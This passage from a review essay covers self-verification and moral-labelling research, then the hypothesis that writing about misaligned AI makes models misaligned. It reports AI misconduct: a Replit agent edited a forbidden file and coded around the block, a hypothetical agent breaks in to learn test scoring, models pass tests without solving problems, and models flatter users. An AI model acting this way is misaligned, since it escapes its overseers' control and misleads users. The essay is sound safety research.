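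Kwang and Swann's article did not address Gregg's argument, but their results are relevant to his point about feelings. The average self-verification effect on emotions, .13, is small but suggests that praise improves the feelings of people with negative self-views somewhat less. *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships* also reports that people with more negative self-views were in a lower mood after positive feedback. That effect was also small, and in the same experiment, feedback that matched people's self-views improved their mood less if those views were negative, which is hard to reconcile with a desire for confirmation. Hoplock et al. (2018) describe an experiment in which people with low self-esteem felt surer of themselves after someone had treated them coldly. Cold treatment could therefore be somewhat reassuring even though it is unpleasant.

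Gregg can explain most of this too. He suggests that praise may distress people because they realise they are not entitled to believe it. His theory is less able to explain cases where people do more than choose which feedback to hear. In the 1982 game, submissive participants became even more submissive after a partner called them dominant. Gregg says that spouses correct each other's opinions because they feel responsible for putting a mistaken partner right. That might also explain the game, but it doesn't explain why people with low self-esteem left jobs that gave them raises.

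### Trusting the source

If Gregg is right, people should stop avoiding contrary feedback once they have good reason to trust it. Ewa Szumowska and three colleagues tested this in *Says Who?* (2022), two preregistered studies with 342 adults. Preregistering a study means recording its hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*, participants had either positive or negative views of their social skills, and feedback contradicting those views came from either a student or an experienced psychologist.

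Participants preferred feedback that matched their self-view when the contrary feedback came from a student. This preference disappeared when the contrary feedback came from a psychologist, and in one of the studies it reversed. People who wanted above all to protect their self-views should have been more wary of the psychologist, whose verdict would be harder to dismiss. This is the best evidence so far for Gregg's side. But wanting to see an expert's opinion is different from wanting continued contact with someone who holds it, and participants could read the report without expecting to meet its author again.

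Markant (2025), in *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, states the argument mathematically. In his model, a person who receives feedback uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update her beliefs about whether she has a trait and whether the source is reliable at the same time. A reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one answers at random.

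Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that she is boring and gives a new acquaintance a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. He tells her that she is not boring. A reliable source would say this only if she were wrong about herself, which she thinks has a probability of .1, while an unreliable one would say it half the time. The probability that he is reliable is now

(.5 × .1) / (.5 × .1 + .5 × .5) ≈ .17.

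Her trust in him has fallen from 50 to 17 per cent, while her belief that she is boring has fallen only from 90 to 75 per cent. If she had been just 60 per cent sure that she was boring, the same remark would have lowered her trust to 44 per cent and her belief to 33 per cent. Swann also predicts that a more certain person will dismiss the speaker while a less certain one will change her mind, but here the difference follows from the arithmetic, even if she has no wish to keep her self-view.

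Markant tested the model with 156 people who answered interview questions and then received four statements about their personality, supposedly from an AI system. Statements that contradicted their self-views lowered their trust in the system and their interest in hearing more from it. Statements that confirmed traits central to their self-concept raised their trust. The experiment shows that people reason roughly as the model predicts, but Markant had asked them to evaluate the system's accuracy, which gave them good reason to think about reliability. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a desire for confirmation also affects people in ordinary conversation.

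A recent preprint, *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, reports results that neither side would have expected. In its first study, 58 Israeli students filled in short questionnaires and received false scores that matched or contradicted their self-ratings. They could then give up part of a cash bonus to retake or avoid a questionnaire. Students paid to retake the questionnaires whose scores had contradicted their self-ratings, especially when the scores had been lower, and to avoid those whose scores had matched. The researchers had predicted that students would pay for confirmation.

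The students may have been curious, but they also considered the low scores inaccurate. Someone who thinks her score is wrong may want to retake the test to correct it, which would itself be self-verification. The researchers therefore ran another study in which participants chose between sources of information, and participants again gave up money for feedback from a valid algorithm that might contradict them. All five studies in the preprint used questionnaires or algorithms rather than people, so they are hard to compare with the early experiment in which Swann and Read's participants paid for confirming feedback.

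### How solid the evidence is

Swann is an author of ten of the 19 feedback-seeking studies in the meta-analysis. The self-verification effect is no weaker in the other nine. Weighted by sample size, it averages .26 in those studies and .23 in his. The two sets of studies differ much more in self-enhancement, which averages .05 in Swann's and .37 in the others. On the rough conversion used earlier, about 41 per cent of people with negative self-views would choose praise in Swann's studies, compared with about 55 per cent in the others. Other researchers have therefore confirmed that self-views affect what people want to hear, but the more surprising claim, that people who think badly of themselves prefer criticism, is supported largely by Swann's experiments.

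The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Kwang and Swann entered the self-enhancement effect as exactly .00 in five of Swann's ten studies. Real effects are seldom exactly zero, so these entries probably stand for results that the original articles reported only as non-significant, without a figure.

Most of the studies were also small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .25, researchers need a little over 120 participants. Only two of the 19 studies had that many, and the smallest had ten. Small studies are especially prone to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers not to submit the rest. Kwang and Swann asked other researchers for articles they had missed, but they reported no test for this bias. The self-verification effect was .45 in both of the two smallest studies, and .00 and .13 in the two largest. Publication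 bias would produce this pattern, but four studies are too few to establish it.

As Swann complained in 1987, many researchers counted even moderately confident students as having negative self-views. If only people with truly negative self-views seek criticism, such studies understate how much those people want it. Gregg avoided this problem in his second study by asking people directly whether they saw themselves positively or negatively, but few of them had the negative self-views the theory is about. Only a quarter considered themselves unattractive, and even fewer considered themselves unintelligent.

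There is little evidence about people outside Western countries. Kwang and Swann used only the American sample from a cross-cultural study by Brown and colleagues. *Self-verification and contextualized self-views* (2006) gives one reason to expect different results elsewhere. People who described themselves in more dialectical terms, meaning that they accepted contradictions in their own character, were more inclined to favour feedback confirming a negative view of themselves in a particular situation. For example, a person who sees herself as confident at home and timid at work may want her colleagues to recognise only the timidity.

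No one appears to have published a preregistered replication of Swann's original choice experiments or a newer meta-analysis of the whole field. The closest to a replication is the part of *Says Who?* in which the contrary feedback came from a student. Participants in that part did prefer feedback that matched their self-views.

Gregg accepts that people with negative self-views respond to praise differently from others, so the dispute is now mostly about why. When feedback comes from strangers, how credible they find it explains much of what they choose to hear. The best evidence for a separate desire for confirmation comes from studies of marriages and jobs, where researchers have the least control over other causes. If Gregg is right, a therapist has to convince a depressed patient that he is wrong about himself, but if Swann is right, the patient may resist even after he begins to believe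 her.

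## Whether people act out a bad moral label

Most research on self-verification concerns how worthy, competent or sociable people think they are. A man who thinks he is dull, and spends his time with people who agree, mainly harms himself. The same desire to confirm a self-view would be more worrying in someone who thinks he is dishonest, because it might lead him to cheat other people.

To test whether a bad self-view causes bad behaviour, researchers need to change what people believe about themselves and then watch how they behave. Showing that people who call themselves dishonest cheat more than others would prove little, since they have presumably noticed what they do. Researchers can try to change a self-view by labelling people, which means telling them they are a certain kind of person or treating them as if they were.

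Sociologists such as Howard Becker and Edwin Lemert built a theory of crime and other deviance around labelling. As Kraut (1973) summarises it in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, people first break a rule for many of the same reasons they do anything else, but once others treat someone as a deviant, he comes to see himself as one, and this self-image keeps him breaking rules. If the theory is right, shaming a thief could make him steal more.

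People in Swann's experiments already held the belief in question, whereas a label comes from someone else. A woman who is told she is selfish must believe it before a wish to confirm it can affect her behavior. If her behavior doesn't change, she may not have believed the label, and if it gets worse, the cause may be resentment rather than a new opinion of herself. Most people think they are fairly decent, so self-verification theory predicts that they will resist a bad moral label, as dominant participants in the 1982 game did when a partner called them submissive.

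### Calling people uncharitable

Kraut contrasted labelling theory with the common-sense view that people avoid behaviour that others disapprove of. Studies of shoplifters by Cameron (1964) and Robin (1963) had suggested that calling someone a thief might stop him stealing, if he was not also jailed. For ethical reasons, Kraut used a milder label. He had three health charities mail appeals to about 500 women in New Haven, Connecticut, expecting few replies. Most of the women could then recall a recent refusal to give.

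A woman collecting for the Heart Association then visited them at home. When someone gave nothing, she offered a leaflet anyway. She told half of these people, chosen at random, that she was giving leaflets to everyone, "even people like you who are uncharitable". She told half of the donors that they were generous and that she wished more people were as charitable. A card attached to the leaflet repeated the label. Everyone else received only the leaflet.

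A week or two later, a man came to collect donations for multiple sclerosis. He did not know what the first canvasser had said to anyone, so he could not treat people according to their label. This rules out behavioural confirmation as an explanation for their donations to him.

Among people who had given to the first charity, those labeled charitable gave an average of 70 cents to the second, and the others gave 41 cents. Among those who had refused, people labeled uncharitable gave an average of 23 cents, and the others gave 33 cents. Only the difference among donors was statistically significant. The two groups of non-donors had 27 people each, and even those without the label gave so little that it could not have lowered the average much. Kraut also suggests that people may have defensively rejected the label.

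The two labels together had a significant effect in the predicted directions, so he concluded that labelling makes people act more consistently with their past behaviour. But he used a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results that favour the hypothesis. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .06, just over the conventional threshold of .05.

The result for the charitable label is also uncertain because, on the second visit, Kraut failed to reach 38 per cent of the people who had been given that label, compared with 17 or 18 per cent of every other group. He assumed that the missing people were out. If some of them saw another collector coming and did not answer, those who did answer would have been the more willing givers, and the label may not have made anyone more generous. This problem does not affect the result for the bad label, because the losses were equal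 in the two groups of non-donors, but that result is too small to distinguish from chance.

Kraut doubted that people simply took the canvasser's word about their character. He thought her remark might have made them notice what they had just done and judge themselves by it. Among people who were not labeled, the amount given to the first charity was almost unrelated to the amount given to the second, which suggests that people seldom draw conclusions about their character from how much they give to one charity. Kraut does not report whether the labels changed how people saw themselves.

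Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, measured self-views. They paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. These people saw themselves as less altruistic than those who signed for nothing, and fewer of them agreed two days later to work on a food drive. This may be because they thought they were less generous, but they may also have expected payment again.

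Kraut also cites an experiment on cheating, which is closer to misconduct than refusing to give to charity is. Elliot Aronson and David Mettee (1968) changed people's self-esteem and found that this affected how much they cheated in a card game. Kraut takes the result as support for labelling, but people with low self-esteem don't necessarily believe they are dishonest. Someone who feels like a failure may cheat because he badly wants to win at something.

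### Telling children that they are tidy

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders to stop littering and to clean up after others. They repeatedly told one group that they were neat and tidy and another that they should be, and told a third group nothing about tidiness. Telling children they were already tidy worked considerably better than telling them they should be. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, shows that these children also made the greatest gain in using the wastebasket. The researchers tested the children again several weeks after the first measurements, so the results cover more than their immediate response to praise.

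Miller and his colleagues suggest that lectures often fail because they imply a bad label. A child who is told she ought to be tidy can infer that she isn't. If children acted out that label, the lecture should have made them messier than the children who heard nothing, but the researchers claim only that it worked less well than the compliment.

The children may also have behaved better because they enjoyed the approval. In a second study, second graders improved at mathematics when the researchers repeatedly told them that they were good at it or well motivated. But children also did well when the researchers simply rewarded them for working on problems, and a reward implies much less about what kind of person a child is.

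This doesn't show that children would become messy if adults kept telling them they were messy. Children have more reason to dispute an insult than a compliment, and the flattering label also had the stronger effect in Kraut's results, though these may be weak evidence.

### When a label is a threat

Bryan, Adams and Monin (2013), in *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater*, found that a bad label can make people behave better. A student experimenter asked 53 people on the Stanford campus to think of a number from 1 to 10, then offered them $5 if it was even. People tend to think of an odd number when asked to do this, so most stood to gain by lying. The experimenter told some of them that the study was about how common "cheating" was on campuses, and others that it was about how common "cheaters" were. In the "cheating" group, 52 per cent said their number was even, compared with 23 per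 cent in the "cheaters" group.

In two further experiments, people at home tossed a coin ten times and reported the results online, earning a dollar for every head. Nobody could check their reports, but honest ones should average five heads. The instructions asked them either not to "cheat" or not to "be a cheater", and the last experiment added a group whose instructions didn't mention cheating. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, repeated that last experiment in Japan with smaller payments, using a plan that reviewers had accepted before data collection began.

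| Average number of heads reported | Participants | "Don't be a cheater" | "Don't cheat" | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | 99 | 5.23 | 6.22 | 6.31 |
| Guo and colleagues | 768 | 4.86 | 5.22 | 5.33 |

In both experiments, people who read "Don't be a cheater" reported fewer heads than the others, while asking people not to cheat made no detectable difference. But the gap between the two wordings shrank from about one head to about a third of a head in ten tosses (from 0.71 to 0.22 standard deviations). Guo and colleagues suspect that the small original sample exaggerated the effect. Savir and Gamliel (2018) repeated the work of Bryan and colleagues in five experiments, with a combined estimate of 0.17. The effect therefore seems real but small.

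"Don't be a cheater" is an odd phrase in Japanese, so people might have paid more attention to it. To check, Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some people had to show that they had read "Don't cheat". This did not make them more honest. The researchers excluded more than a third of participants, mostly because they finished too quickly to have tossed the coin properly, and this weakens the replication.

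Bryan and colleagues explain their results by saying that people like to cheat a little and still think of themselves as honest, which is harder when the instructions connect cheating to the kind of person who does it. This explanation draws partly on *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008), but nineteen replications of its moral-reminder experiment, with 4,674 people, found that the reminder did not reduce cheating. People who received it claimed very slightly more correct answers. A general moral reminder differs from the word "cheater", so the replications do not contradict the coin-tossing results, but they make the explanation less secure.

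Kraut's canvasser labeled people after they had refused to give. Bryan and colleagues told people before they reported any tosses that they would be cheaters if they cheated. Anyone who disliked that label could avoid it by giving up a few dollars, which is why it had the opposite effect. If the word had simply led people to think of themselves as cheaters, they should have cheated more.

Self-verification theory can explain the participants' honesty, since people who believe they are honest would want to keep that belief. Self-enhancement explains it equally well, because people don't want to see themselves as cheaters. To separate the two motives, researchers would need participants who are already convinced that they are cheaters. The word "cheater" should make even these people more honest if self-enhancement is at work, but not if self-verification is stronger, in which case it might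 make them cheat more. Bryan and colleagues did not measure what participants thought of their own honesty beforehand.

They warn that the wording could backfire on someone who reads it and cheats anyway, because he might conclude that he is a cheater and cheat again. They did not test this, but Guo and colleagues describe a similar problem with a flattering label. Asking children to "be helpers" at first makes them more helpful than asking them to help, but after a setback it can make them less helpful. A child who tried to be a helper and failed may doubt that she is one.

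### Official labels

A court's label is much harder to escape than a word in a set of instructions. In Florida, judges can withhold a formal conviction from someone they have found guilty of a felony and sentenced to probation. That person keeps their civil rights and may lawfully say they have no felony conviction. *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) compared people who received the formal label with those who did not, using records of 71,548 men and 24,371 women sentenced between 2000 and 2002. Those with the label were significantly more likely to commit another felony and be convicted of it within two years.

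Everyone in the study knew that a court had found them guilty, so both groups had reason to think of themselves as offenders. The state officially called only one group felons, and that label had further consequences. In a press release from his university, FSU's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, Chiricos says that people who avoid the label can look for work "without impediment". A man who can't find a job because he has to declare a felony may steal for money, regardless of how he sees himself.

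Police and prosecutors may also treat a known felon differently. If they watch him more closely or are less willing to drop a charge, he will have more convictions even if he commits no more crimes than anyone else. Another difficulty is that judges presumably withhold the label from people who seem unlikely to offend again. Researchers can adjust for an offender's age and record, but not for everything a judge noticed in court.

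Controlled trials reduce the problem of judges' choices. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) reviewed 29 such trials, with 7,304 young people. The trials compared taking young offenders through the justice system with releasing them or sending them to a diversion programme outside it. In almost all the results, formal processing appeared to increase delinquency, whether researchers measured how many young people reoffended, how often, how seriously, or how much offending they admitted to.

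Young people's own reports of offending are especially useful here because closer policing would raise the number of arrests but not the number of offenses they admit to in a questionnaire. Job loss is also a less likely explanation than in Florida, since many juveniles are too young to have had much of a job.

Even so, a changed self-view isn't the only possible explanation. A court case can bring a boy into contact with other delinquents, and his teachers may expect less of him afterwards. Petrosino and colleagues also found that formal processing did much worse relative to diversion programmes than relative to doing nothing. If the label caused all the harm, diversion and doing nothing should have looked about equally good, because both avoid a formal record. Some of diversion's advantage probably comes from the help the programmes give.

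### When a bad label sticks

The experiments and the court studies suggest that people resist a bad label when they can still prove it wrong. Someone tossing coins at home can show himself that he isn't a cheater by reporting his results honestly, but a felon can't undo his conviction by being honest next week, so the label gives him less reason to behave well. This would also explain how being called a thief could stop a shoplifter who has a respectable life to return to, although so would fear of the police.

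Repetition and agreement probably matter as well. Kraut points out that courts apply their labels in public, with the authority of the whole community, and that other people then keep reminding the offender of them. One rude remark on a doorstep is much weaker. Swann would also expect repetition and agreement to matter, because he thinks other people play a part in any lasting change to a self-view. The labels most likely to change someone's self-view therefore also lose him his job and his friends, which makes the effect of the self-view hard to isolate.

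Being sure that they are decent should protect people from acting out a bad moral label, but the Florida records don't clearly support this. The label had a stronger effect on people with no conviction before the age of 30, who had presumably had longer to come to see themselves as law-abiding. They may have had better jobs to lose. The label may also have been new information to them, whereas people with several convictions already knew how the courts saw them. Either way, the result does not look like self-verification, because the label had less effect on people with long records, who were the most likely to see themselves as criminals already.

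Self-verification could begin once someone has accepted the label. A young man who thinks of himself as a criminal might prefer friends who expect him to steal, and feel uneasy with an employer who trusts him with the keys. None of these studies followed people long enough, or asked them enough about themselves, to show whether this happens. Researchers could measure offenders' self-views before and after sentencing, then compare offenders within the group who kept their jobs. If those who had come to see themselves as criminals were more likely to offend again, and to turn down people who thought better of them, that would be much stronger evidence that people do wrong to match a bad opinion of themselves.

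## The argument that AI models may confirm a bad self-image

When a canvasser tells a woman she is uncharitable, she can remember times when she gave, but a language model has much less evidence to counter a bad description of itself. Nearly everything it can report about AI comes from training, and many of its training texts are about machines that deceive people or turn on them.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that such text might help produce the conduct it describes. He feared that models would become misaligned, meaning they would act against the intentions of their developers or users, for example by deceiving them. Researchers call his hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment.

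### From stories to conduct

Turner's argument starts from the fact that pretraining data includes science fiction, blog posts and research papers about AI systems with bad goals. The data also includes stories about murderers and swindlers, so stories about AI are a special danger only if a model connects them with itself.

A model can apply what it has read about AIs to itself once it has learned that it is an AI. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) compares this step to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Developers supply a model with the missing fact in post-training, when they teach it to call itself an AI with a particular name and maker.

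Turner then supposes that a model's learned expectations about AIs affect its behavior. He points to a model that had written about preferring to stay in operation. Researchers had used an influence function, which estimates how much each training document contributed to an output, and the top document was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the comments on Turner's post, Bronson Schoen replied that the second document on the list was about a man too weak to crawl away from a snake. That document has nothing to do with AI, so a model could apparently learn about self-preservation without reading about machines.

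Another commenter mentioned a more literal case from Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude 4. An early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from a scenario in one of Anthropic's papers on misaligned AI. The model had apparently mistaken a fiction about an earlier Claude for a fact about its own training. This shows that published text about a model can affect how a later model describes itself, though not that the later model behaves worse as a result.

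Finally, the tendency has to survive post-training, in which developers reward honest and helpful answers. Most of the dispute is about this step. Turner described the effect as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. In his post, he asked researchers to measure it in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale before trying them at an AI company.

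### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description of a behaviour without seeing any examples of it. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. They described one of these, Pangolin, as answering in German. They then gave the model a prompt that named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English, and checked whether it replied in German.

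After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6 per cent of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. It had scored 2 per cent before this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17 per cent. This matters for Turner's argument because people describe dangerous AI in thousands of different ways.

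Seventeen per cent is still low. Even the smallest models could repeat what they had read about a chatbot, so the hard part was acting on it. But accuracy rose with model size, and GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the figure is probably a poor guide to current models.

In a harder version, the question mentioned only the company that made Pangolin. To answer in German, the model had to combine a document about who made Pangolin with another about what Pangolin does. The best average score was 9 per cent. Turner worries about an inference of the same form, since "AIs deceive people" and "this model is an AI" usually appear in different places.

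A model might also learn to discount some of what it reads. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news sources, one of which was right more often. When that source was right three-quarters of the time, the model repeated its description for 92 per cent of new chatbots. Perhaps models can also learn that novels are a bad guide to real AI. However, the researchers showed the effect only for repeating descriptions, and their early attempts to extend it to behaviour were inconclusive.

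Their last experiment added rewards. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, wrote film reviews and received up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The instructions didn't mention German. Models that hadn't been trained on text about Pangolin didn't learn to get the bonus. Those that had were writing in German 88 per cent of the time after 500 training steps. They then tended to answer in German even when the researchers named a different chatbot.

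The description first prompted the behaviour, but the reward turned the behaviour into a habit that no longer depended on the description. If stories about AI worked this way, a model might get the idea of cheating from something it had read and keep doing it because cheating was rewarded. Correcting the model's opinion of AI would then do little to stop the cheating.

These experiments don't quite concern a self-description, because the researchers told the model which chatbot to imitate. Also, no one had trained the model not to answer in German, whereas developers train their assistants not to lie.

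### An assistant with missing traits

Pangolin had only a one-line description for a character, and the assistants that companies offer to the public started out with little more, according to *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025). *Jan's Shortform*, a critical response, summarises the essay's argument. When developers first had models play a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no such assistants to imitate. The developers specified a few traits, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the model had to fill in the rest. Later models could draw on what people had written about earlier ones, including predictions that they would turn out badly.

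In a follow-up comment on *the void*, nostalgebraist wrote that most noticeable traits of today's assistants either were chosen by people, perhaps thoughtlessly, or arose as models filled in details that developers had left out.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, take a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why Claude has sometimes spoken as if it were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers are unlikely to have trained for this behavior, but it is what one would expect if the model fills gaps in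 the Assistant's character with human traits.

An AI model may also fill gaps in its self-image with traits of fictional machines. Researchers wrote the start of an answer for Claude Opus 4, a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and had the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI that destroys the world. Marks and colleagues point out that post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the detail almost certainly came from pretraining. But because the researchers had already written that the model had a secret goal, its answer is evidence of what kind of secret goal it associates with an AI, and only very weak evidence of whether it has one.

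Richard Ngo, replying to nostalgebraist, suggested that people also fill in thin identities. A child may want to be polite before she really knows what politeness involves, then work out the details as she grows up. This resembles Swann's idea that people use their self-views to decide how to act. But self-verification requires defending a belief about oneself, and a child who is working out what "polite" means is not yet doing that.

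### Three mechanisms that look alike

If an assistant tells a user that its program passed a test the program failed, the model may simply be continuing a story. When the conversation resembles scenes in which an AI hides something, a lie is a likely next line. If so, a conversation that opened differently would bring out a different character.

Alternatively, training may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI that conceals its failures, and this self-description may affect its behaviour even when nothing in the conversation resembles science fiction. The two explanations overlap, since Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one of the characters a model predicts. But to stop the lying, researchers would have to change the scene under the first explanation and the self-description under the second. It is also possible, as a commenter on *the void* suggested, that the self-description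 has no effect on behaviour, in which case editing it would change only how a model talks about itself.

To show self-verification, a model that sees itself as deceptive would have to favour evidence that it is deceptive over equally credible evidence that it is honest, and resist efforts to correct its self-view. If Swann's theory carried over to AI models, the model would resist most when it was most certain of that view.

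| Test | Predicting a character | Self-description that spreads | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task, with nothing about AI in it | Little misconduct | Misconduct here too | Misconduct here too |
| A user praises the model's honesty | Behaves as a praised character would in that scene | Little change | Disputes the praise, or behaves worse |
| A user corrects its self-description with good evidence | Adopts the correction for that conversation | Accepts it as readily as a correction about another AI | Resists it more than a correction about another AI |
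| It chooses between two equally credible reports on its conduct | Picks whichever suits the scene | No preference | Picks the unfavourable one |
| Developers retrain it on a better description | Improves, but the right scene may bring the old character back | Improves across many tasks | Improves slowly, and seeks support for the old description |

The predictions in the last column are the hardest to test, because a model can imitate self-verification. Its training text includes many examples of people rejecting compliments, and a model playing someone insecure would reject them too. Researchers could test for this by having the same model play several characters. If it rejected compliments only when playing the insecure ones, imitation would be enough to explain the result.

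Gregg's objection to Swann also applies here. A model that has learned it is deceptive has reason to find praise of its honesty less credible, and by Markant's arithmetic it would trust the speaker less, even if it had no wish to stay the same. The table therefore compares corrections about the model with corrections about another AI. If the model were initially equally sure of both beliefs, and the evidence against them were equally strong, credibility could not easily explain why it resisted corrections about itself more.

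Models also have fewer ways to protect a self-description than people do. An assistant in a chat does not pick its users and often has no record of earlier conversations. Even so, a bad description could persist from one model to the next. The pseudonymous writer janus, also replying to nostalgebraist, gave the example of Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes used for itself in 2023, when it became notorious for hostile replies. If a later model imitates Sydney and its developers penalise every mention of the name, the model may learn to hide the resemblance. If people then notice the evasions and write about them, the next model could learn from their writing that all assistants are secretly like Sydney.

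This is much like what happened to Ruth, whose low opinion of herself made her colleagues colder toward her, which in turn supported that opinion. But the loop doesn't require a preference for confirmation. janus thought developers should instead train the later model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and to describe itself as a different model that can behave differently.

### How much post-training can undo

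The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario about misaligned AI, has responded to the complaint that such scenarios might cause the misalignment they warn about. The group argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values compared with post-training. It cites Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Claude even seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet and most fictional robots care less about it.

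Claude's concern for animals can also support the other side. In the follow-up comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist imagines a developer who is surprised to discover this concern and asks whether anyone knows how it happened. If nobody at Anthropic set out to train it, the trait shows that models can acquire values their developers did not specify, but not that those values come from stories about AI.

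Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who otherwise agreed with most of the essay, offered a simple model of why post-training should outweigh writing about misalignment. It assumes that an AI can play only a good persona or a bad one. The writing might shift the odds towards the bad persona by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds, but post-training shifts them much further towards the good one. For instance, if the odds started out even and post-training supplied 20 bits (an invented figure), the good persona would be about a million times as likely as the bad one. Two bits in the other direction would reduce this to about 260,000 times.

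The calculation assumes that the two personas behave differently during post-training. But in many stories, a treacherous AI behaves perfectly until its makers stop watching. Such a character would give the same good answers in training as an honest one, so rewarding those answers would do little to favour honesty. Jan Kulveit had a related worry that heavy training pressure might entrench something like a persona that lives under Orwellian surveillance and is fluent in doublethink. Vivek Hebbar doubted that real training behaves enough like a probability calculation for the argument to work. He thought it might at best halve the concern, and wanted research on how well early biases withstand later training.

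The AI Futures Project also expected post-training to become more important as companies used more of their computing power to reward models for solving hard problems, but it acknowledged that it knew of no formal argument linking a stage's share of computing power to its share of influence over a model's values. A reader objected that a model may fall back on characters it learned earlier when it faces situations unlike any in post-training. The reader thought chatbots that encourage people's delusions might be copying literary flatterers such as Iago. The AI Futures Project attributes flattery to what developers rewarded, which seems the simpler explanation, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

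### Misconduct without a self-image

Rewards can also explain more serious misconduct. The AI Futures Project describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited an important file despite instructions not to. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change themselves. Editing the file was the most natural way to solve its problem, so an agent trained to solve problems had reason to keep trying, whatever it had read about AI.

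The same reasoning would apply if an agent taking a test of its hacking ability broke into another company's computers to learn how the test was scored. If its training had rewarded high scores, it would have reason to investigate the scoring even if every book it had learned from portrayed AI as trustworthy.

The reward would explain such an agent's goal, but a negative view of AI could still have made it more willing to break in. Researchers could test this by training one model on text with many stories about treacherous AI and another on text without them, then giving both the same reward training. If both broke in equally often, the stories would have made no difference.

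Rewards and self-descriptions may also affect each other. In his reply to nostalgebraist, Sam Marks of Anthropic pointed out that imperfect supervision sometimes rewards models for bad behaviour, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Good stories about AI would then conflict with the model's own record of cheating. Marks, Lindsey and Olah later argued that training on a misdeed makes the Assistant more like a character who would commit it. People may likewise judge themselves by what they have just done, as Kraut suspected his donors did. In that case the misconduct would cause the bad self-description, which might then encourage further misconduct.

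### Whether to write less or change the data

If stories make models worse, one response would be to stop writing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed with Turner's claims but asked him to add that people should still discuss misalignment openly. Turner at first called this "defensive writing" and said that whether the text should exist was an empirical question. He then added a warning, telling readers to intervene on AI training and leave human conversations alone. He also doubted that self-censorship could remove enough text to matter, since a training set contains trillions of words and word fragments.

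Martin Randall argued in the same discussion that writing about misaligned AI would have been a mistake only if that writing can make models misaligned and other human text can't. Even then, developers would have to deal with the problem because *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exists. If no human text can make models misaligned, the writing did negligible harm. If ordinary human text can, developers need to know, and somebody has to write about misalignment to tell them.

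Randall's argument is less convincing if the harm grows with the amount of text, because each new story would then add a little. The AI Futures Project answers that one more story would make very little difference, except that a future AI might identify with the AI in the project's scenario if that scenario proved eerily accurate. A reply in *Jan's Shortform* adds that safety researchers may have more influence than the amount they write would suggest, because they also help train the assistants and set expectations for them. One of Turner's readers suggested, as a compromise, that websites publish such discussions but try to block the programs that collect training data.

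Nostalgebraist has also denied wanting people to stop discussing misalignment. He wants them to describe good AI characters in as much detail as they now describe dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project suggests that if bad stories can make models worse, a million stories about cooperative AI might make them better. It thinks developers should leave the bad stories out of the training data or tell models not to worry about them. Turner has suggested giving more weight to favourable text and changing what a model associates with itself, for example by giving it a new symbol to use in place of "AI". A commenter worried that a model with one clearly defined good persona might also readily adopt its exact opposite, and Turner asked whether there was any evidence of this.

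The commenter Raemon objected that a capable AI would rediscover deception by itself, and that an AI helping to make its successors safe would need to know how they might go wrong. Turner answered that he was not trying to keep models ignorant. A model can know that deception exists without having learned from thousands of documents that AIs deceive people.

Marks doubted that better stories would help much, partly because developers don't control everything a deployed model reads. A user can threaten it or tell it that humans are its enemies, and carefully selecting the pretraining text won't prevent that. janus thought that a safety method that depends on models never encountering certain ideas would probably fail at some point, and that an early failure might be better, while people can still learn from it.

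## Experiments on what models read about AI

Turner asked researchers to measure whether text about misaligned AI makes models misaligned. Several groups have now tried this by training models identically except for the text about AI, then comparing how the models behave.

### Documents about cheating

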